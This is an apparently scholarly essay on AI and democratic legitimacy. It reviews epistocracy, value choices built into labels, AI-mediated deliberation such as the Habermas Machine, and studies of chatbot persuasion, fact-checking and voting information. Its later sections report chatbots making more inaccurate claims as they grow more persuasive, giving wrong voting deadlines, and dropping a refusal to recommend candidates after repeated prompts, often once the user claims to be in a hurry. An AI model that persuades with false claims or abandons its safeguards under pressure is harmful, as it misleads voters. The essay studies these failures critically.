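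Widespread use of one model could also weaken the human supports. In another chapter of the same book, Jane Mansbridge and colleagues describe how the parts of a democracy can correct each other, as when journalists or patients' groups notice something that medical experts have missed. This fails when the parts are so closely tied that they all make the same mistake. If the Treasury, the opposition, the newspapers and the courts all consulted one model about the land tax, they could all repeat its error while appearing to check the policy independently.

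Even with all four supports in place, Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, thinks Christiano asks for too much blind trust. In her view, the arrangement must be reliable, and citizens must also have evidence that it is, such as information about the experts' character or the safeguards against deception. This is a sensible middle position, because citizens don't have to check the oracle's reasoning but must be able to see who tested it, on what questions, and what happened when it failed. It also explains why a central bank can be legitimate when the oracle isn't. The bank's model may be just as hard for most people to follow, but rival economists publish criticisms of its forecasts and legislators can question its governor.

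### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

Some people know more about politics than others, and philosophers have long been tempted to give them more power. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated. Rule by those who know best is called epistocracy. Danaher sets out an argument for it, taken from Estlund: some decisions are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on who made them, some people are better at recognising the good ones, and decisions would therefore be more legitimate if those people made them.

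In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them, but denies that this entitles those people to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. To have authority over others, experts would need a justification that no reasonable person could reject, and people can reasonably reject almost any claim about who knows best. For example, graduates may know more on average than other voters but also share prejudices that nobody has thought to measure. A person can reasonably suspect this even if she turns out to be wrong.

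The oracle's public record on facts partly addresses this, since a reasonable person would have trouble dismissing 10,000 correct answers. But she could still suspect that the company that built the oracle had given it a slanted view of fairness, and no test could rule this out, because there is no agreed set of correct answers about fairness to mark it against. The pre-emption view, that an authority's judgement should replace one's own, may give her reason to believe the oracle about the price of land, but it doesn't follow that she must obey the oracle.

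Epistemic democrats believe democracy is valuable at least partly because it tends to reach good decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore argues that a large and varied group can often outdo a few clever people who think alike, because someone in it is likely to notice what the others have missed. The Marquis de Condorcet made a mathematical argument for majority voting. If 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 55% of the time, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. Real voters are much less independent, since they read the same news and listen to the same friends.

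Estlund, who is also an epistemic democrat, can value democracy for its good decisions without accepting that a machine that made better ones would be a reason to replace it. He points out that tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, so anyone who prefers a vote must expect it to do better than chance. But he compares democracy only with other arrangements that all reasonable people could accept, and a machine that decided better could still fail that test. The drawback of his view is that a country that turned the machine down would sometimes make worse decisions, and people would suffer for them.

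Landemore's argument offers less protection, because it depends on the group doing better. Someone who accepts it might keep the vote and let the machine advise everyone, but this could backfire. If all 1,001 voters in Condorcet's example follow an adviser that is right 90% of the time, each is right far more often than before, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time because they all make the adviser's mistakes. Voters would do better to form a view before consulting it, though if it were right 99.99% of the time, they should simply follow it.

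It is also unclear what "better decisions" means when people disagree about aims. The political theorist Sean Ingham has argued that if a democratic procedure were 99% likely to find the right answer to a political question, the losers would have to conclude that they had been wrong. Hardly anyone thinks a vote on abortion should settle the moral question in this way. The same difficulty applies to a machine, because anyone who says it decided the abortion question better than the voters has already taken a side on that question.

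When people agree on the aim, epistemic democrats therefore have good reason to let a proven machine advise, and even make routine choices such as where to send gritting lorries. Voters delegate power to central banks in much the same way, and a legislature can take it back. But on disputed questions of value, nobody could establish that the machine had done better, so its supposed superiority is no argument for letting it decide.

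### How a label can settle a question of value

Whoever chooses a program's labels can move from factual claims to value judgements without anyone noticing. Suppose the Treasury wants a program that predicts which tax reforms will succeed, and has economists label hundreds of past reforms as successes or failures. The program may recommend different types of reform depending on whether "success" means higher average income or higher income for the poorest fifth.

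| | Change in average household income | Change for the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Reform A | +£300 | −£100 |
| Reform B | +£200 | +£150 |

A program trained on the first definition would recommend reform A, and one trained on the second would recommend B. Both might match their labels 95% of the time, so a member of Parliament who asked how accurate the program was would hear the same figure either way. By the time Parliament debated the recommendation, someone in the Treasury would already have decided how much the poor should count. Both records could be perfectly accurate, unlike in the usual trouble with proxies, where a record fails to match the fact it stands for.

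Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025 of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other terrorist groups, and revoking the visas of those it found. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It did not explain how it used the program or show the students its evidence. Whoever labels posts for such a program has to decide whether a slogan such as "from the river to the sea" counts as support for terrorism. If they decide it does, a program that flags every post containing the slogan will look accurate in testing, even though people disagree about what the slogan means.

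A program that is supposed to report what the public wants can also settle a question of value in advance. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes software that collects people's statements on an issue, has them rate one another's, and picks out those that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. Suppose 60 townspeople and 40 villagers rate two statements about a road charge. The first has support from 58 townspeople and 4 villagers, and the second from 33 townspeople and 25 villagers. A simple count favours the first by 62 to 58, while software designed to find common ground would favour the second. Neither rule is mistaken, but each reflects a view about how much a majority should get its way. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no single collective will exists for a program to discover, so its summaries should guide debate and never bind anyone.

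### Letting the public choose the test

If labels and tests involve political choices, the public could make those choices openly. Pamuk thinks Binns leaves too little room for this, because he asks what all reasonable people would accept instead of letting actual citizens argue about it. She would require governments to justify a system as a whole by explaining why they set it up to pursue a particular target, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. Citizens would judge these explanations by standards they had worked out through politics. For the visa program, they would need to know which examples defined support for terrorism, whose posts it was trained on, and how much a wrongly revoked visa counted against a missed sympathiser.

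Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that graded England's A-levels in 2020. The public could connect its results to choices Ofqual had made, such as limiting grade inflation and treating small classes differently. After the protests, the head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education left their posts. Pamuk attributes much of this to the government's explanations. But every pupil could also compare her grade with her teacher's prediction, and a system that harmed people without their knowledge would probably cause much less outrage.

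Publishing technical information isn't enough. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a program to score the risk that a child reported to its welfare service will come to harm. The county released a lot of data and paid for outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the program was biased against Black or poor families, and the argument stayed largely among academics. According to Pamuk, officials never defended their aims in a forum that would reach the families most affected.

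*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes involving the public before anyone builds the system. The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Abiri objects that a private company is making political choices for everyone, and proposes that citizens draft the constitution through hearings and assemblies. Developers would then have to train every frontier model used in the country on it. Abiri presents this as a thought experiment, and accepts that a public constitution would not make a model's individual decisions easier to understand.

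The larger difficulty is that principles are too general. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could have signed a constitution requiring the program to be fair. Citizens would have more control if they chose the tests, because choosing a test means deciding which errors count and how much. Suppose a jury of citizens decided that wrongly revoking a student's visa is nine times as bad as missing a real supporter of terrorism. By the formula for the burden of proof, officials should then act only when they are more than 90% sure. Engineers could measure whether the program's flags were reliable enough to meet that standard, and a student could cite it when contesting a decision.

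Citizens' choices should have limits. Citizens shouldn't vote on the labels for questions of fact, such as whether a particular boy is 16, because they have no special knowledge of the answer. A majority might also choose a test that ignored errors about an unpopular minority, which is a reason to let courts enforce basic rights whatever the public prefers. But people also need to be able to reject a system altogether. Amsterdam chose a definition of fairness for Smart Check with unusual care, but the council of benefit recipients objected to having the program at all, which a choice between tests would not have addressed.

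A small group of citizens can't automatically speak for everyone else. The Canadian provinces of British Columbia and Ontario each had a citizens' assembly propose a new electoral system, then held a referendum on the proposal. It won 58% of the vote in British Columbia and 37% in Ontario. Mansbridge and colleagues note that newspapers in British Columbia were friendlier and explained more about how the assembly worked. The two proposals also differed, so press coverage may not account for the gap. But people who had never heard of an assembly on testing standards would have little reason to treat its choices as their own.

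Finally, the public can decide what a system should be tested against, but it can't create the record needed for the test. An assembly might reasonably want courts to test risk scores against actual reoffending, but no full record of it exists. The assembly would then have to choose between accepting arrest records despite their known faults, paying for victim surveys to estimate how large those faults are, and telling courts not to use the scores.

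## What experiments and surveys show about AI in public debate

A citizens' assembly could choose how a government tests its AI systems, but assemblies are expensive and seldom have more than about 200 members. Some researchers have therefore tried using AI to let many more people deliberate. Others study what happens when a chatbot argues for one side, or when people ask it to settle an argument. Most of these experiments measure whether people liked, believed or accepted what the AI wrote, and fewer check whether it was true.

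### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a mediator built from language models. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each of the five would rank the drafts, and the system counts those predictions as votes in a simulated election.

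Suppose two members of a group want to lower the voting age for all elections, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to lower it only for local elections. The other four all rank the local option second. A draft proposing that option is only one member's first choice, but it beats each of the other two by three votes to two. The Habermas Machine's voting rule always picks a draft that beats every rival head-to-head, if there is one. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the members vote again.

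The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. Mediators earned a bonus for every statement their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator. They needed several minutes to write a statement, which the machine does in seconds.

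Group members also moved closer to agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. If a group of five goes from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split, its agreement rises from 20 points to 60. The average rise was about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. Agreement didn't change in separate groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

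The statements represented minority opinions fairly. These opinions made up 29% of the total, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. But people still drifted towards the majority, which grew in roughly 30% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Participants know best whether a statement expresses their own view, so their endorsement is a good check that it does. Consult's themes never get this check. But endorsement doesn't verify facts. If all five members wrongly believe that crime is rising, they can unanimously approve a statement that repeats the mistake. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system does no fact-checking. They also ran a virtual assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, without the expert testimony that assemblies normally hear. Support for reducing the number of people in prison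 rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no sign that slanted drafts caused such shifts, but it is not known whether the participants ended up better informed about prisons.

In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that an opaque and unpredictable system can undermine the legitimacy of its output. They propose building fairness into the voting rule, where anyone can see it, and note that a different rule could amplify minority voices. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critics' views. Palomo Hernández argues that the system's targets, training data and voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe argues that Habermas himself never thought discussion should aim at consensus.

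Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated Volpe's objection in 2024, writing that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly, even if they don't agree with all of it. That is a reasonable defence if officials use the statement as a record of a discussion, but a weaker one if a minister cites it as proof of public agreement, because the system selects drafts for how widely people will endorse them. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, objects on different grounds, arguing that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic participation. The participants never met, so the experiments can't show what meeting would have added.

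### Accepting a decision one voted against

Governments often have to act while people still disagree. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result as legitimate "losers' consent." In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase it. They had 181 Americans vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. A voice-based AI system had earlier interviewed about half of the participants for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half of the participants saw a chart that arranged interviewees by how much a language model predicted they would support the proposal, and could click on people to hear recordings of them. Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them.

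The chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant above about three quarters of the others. The interview raised people's sense of being heard by 0.51 standard deviations. But among people who had given an interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. This is discouraging, because a real system would need to interview people before it had anything to put on the chart. The researchers suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested and were more resentful when they lost. They also recruited the interviewed and non-interviewed participants separately, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

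The results of the votes were fake. Fulay and colleagues chose which interviewees to show so that supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. This was a sensible way to study people who lose a vote, but it means the chart increased people's trust in a rigged one. One participant who hadn't seen the chart correctly called the process "rigged" in a later interview. People's feeling that a procedure is fair is therefore poor evidence that it is. The experiment also can't show that AI was responsible for the gain. People without the chart saw almost nothing about the other voters, so a page of recordings chosen by a person might have worked as well.

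People may also want to debate whether a government should use a machine at all. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 43 people explanations of an Austrian program that would have scored job-seekers' chances of finding work. The employment agency had suspended the program in 2021 after privacy objections. Twelve people studied it alone and the rest discussed it in eight small groups. The groups reached a shared understanding and found arguments on both sides, while those working alone read the explanations in more depth and did better on the study's tasks. This was a small interview study, so we can't tell from it how large the difference would be elsewhere. But the results suggest that members of an assembly should have time to study a system alone before they discuss it.

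### How far chatbots can change opinions

The Habermas Machine is designed to represent opinions, but a campaign could use a similar language model to change them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the models moved opinion 9.4 points further than in a control group. In one of the studies, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

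The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point.

Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the share fell as the models became more persuasive. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. This combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average was fewer than six claims, with 16% inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive combination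 would hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the cause of the persuasion. When told to make things up, one model made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A language model with web search rated the claims for accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is close enough for comparing versions, though some individual ratings were probably wrong.

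Newer models may be able to persuade people without becoming less accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot persuaded people mostly with accurate information. It made almost three times as many claims per message as the chatbots in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. However, this result comes from only one model.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled debaters in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for doing well.

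| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI led largely because it wrote faster. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters. AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

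These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Even 1.9 points could matter in a close election, but a campaign would first have to get voters into similar conversations. Those in the study typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were paid to take part.

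Most worryingly, participants seemed poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants feeling that they had learned a lot. A voter who talks to one chatbot has no opponent to point out its mistakes, unlike the people who read a debate between two AI systems in the study by Rahman and colleagues. If listeners can't filter out false claims, accuracy depends on the companies that build the models and the campaigns that use them.

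### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

Users of the social network X can reply to a post and ask a chatbot to check it. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to X's chatbot, Grok, in the six months after X integrated it into the site. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand analysed about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, from between February and September 2025. Their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, reports how often the chatbots agreed with each other on posts both rated, and with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

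| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

The realistic target for a chatbot is therefore 64% rather than 100%. On 13.6% of posts, one of the two chatbots rated a claim true and the other rated it false. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so their error rates across all the posts add up to at least 13.6%. The versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its developer interface agreed with fact-checkers about as often as fact-checkers agreed with one another. A test of those versions would have overstated how well the chatbot on X performed.

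Agreement with published fact-checks can also be a misleading measure of an AI system's accuracy, because professionals mostly choose claims that look false. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that 8.0% of professional verdicts in a large collection were "true", compared with 51.4% of Grok's true-or-false answers about posts on X. A program that never called anything true would match 92% of the professional verdicts. People ask Grok about posts that no professional would bother to check, so its higher share of "true" answers doesn't show that it is too lenient.

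X also has Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and the site favours those that people of different political views rate as helpful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) entered notes written by language models and found that they got more positive ratings across the political spectrum than notes written by people. This shows that people with opposing views can accept a machine's correction. As with the Habermas Machine, though, approval from both sides doesn't establish that a note is true.

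Renault, Mosleh and Rand found in an experiment with 1,592 Americans that reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when told that it came from Perplexity. On X, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. The experiment measured beliefs soon after people read the fact-check, so it can't show whether the corrections last.

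### Wrong answers about how to vote

Questions about registration deadlines and polling places are an unusually good test of chatbots because they have official answers. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported one such test for the American broadcaster NPR the day before the November midterm elections. The consultancy Dewey Square Group had put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for a non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

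Error rates varied widely among the seven chatbots. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven answered equally many questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall average of 13.9% is therefore less useful to a voter than the rate for the chatbot she uses.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its developer interface, so some safeguards may have been inactive. This objection is fair in principle, as Grok's results show, but the non-profit said it had compared Claude's answers on the web with those from the developer interface and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

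NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for in races in New York. All five refused at first, but four gave lists of candidates to a liberal and a conservative voter after two or three more prompts, often once the voter claimed to be in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. Both replies concern how often people ask such questions, which NPR didn't try to measure, and neither explains why a chatbot should drop its refusal when a voter claims to be in a hurry.

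Other tests found higher error rates with different questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Washington Post, 2026), Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. A full guide contains dozens of facts, so it is much more likely to include an error than an answer about one deadline. The error rates from these tests therefore can't be ranked against each other.

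Results also go out of date. While States United's *AI and Elections* was in progress, Google's AI search began giving lists of links instead of written summaries, so the researchers could no longer test the product they had started with.

A voter who doesn't ask a chatbot may still get wrong information elsewhere. The research described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* included trials with 2,858 people in Britain, whose knowledge of political issues improved about as much from talking to a chatbot as from searching the internet (Luettgau et al., 2025). This is reassuring about political issues in general, but less so about deadlines, because a single wrong date can keep someone from voting.

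### Trust in machines and in officials

Surveys show no general preference for machines or officials. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would give some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of people in Britain were against. The question measures dissatisfaction with politicians as well as trust in machines, and respondents had no evidence about how well the algorithm would perform.

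Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) had 572 people judge European Union decisions made by politicians, by an AI system or by both together. People tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, but they rated the process and results about as highly when politicians used AI as when they decided without it. The study predates the spread of chatbots, so opinions may have changed since. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, including 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain that gap, because people in both groups use many of the same products and language models generally work best in English.

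Other evidence also suggests that people's trust in AI depends only weakly on its accuracy. Grok and Perplexity agreed with fact-checkers at similar rates, but which one people chose depended heavily on their politics. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that, in an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, those who used an AI guide built on data from the non-partisan site Ballotpedia rated it accurate and trustworthy. The guide may well have deserved this rating, since it drew on a reliable source. But participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so high user ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

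A survey could test whether trust in chatbots matches their accuracy by asking people how much they trust each of the seven on voting rules and comparing the responses with the measured error rates. It could then show half the respondents those rates and ask again. If trust in Claude and ChatGPT hardly changed after respondents learned that one was wrong three times as often as the other, publishing test results would do little to help voters choose between them.
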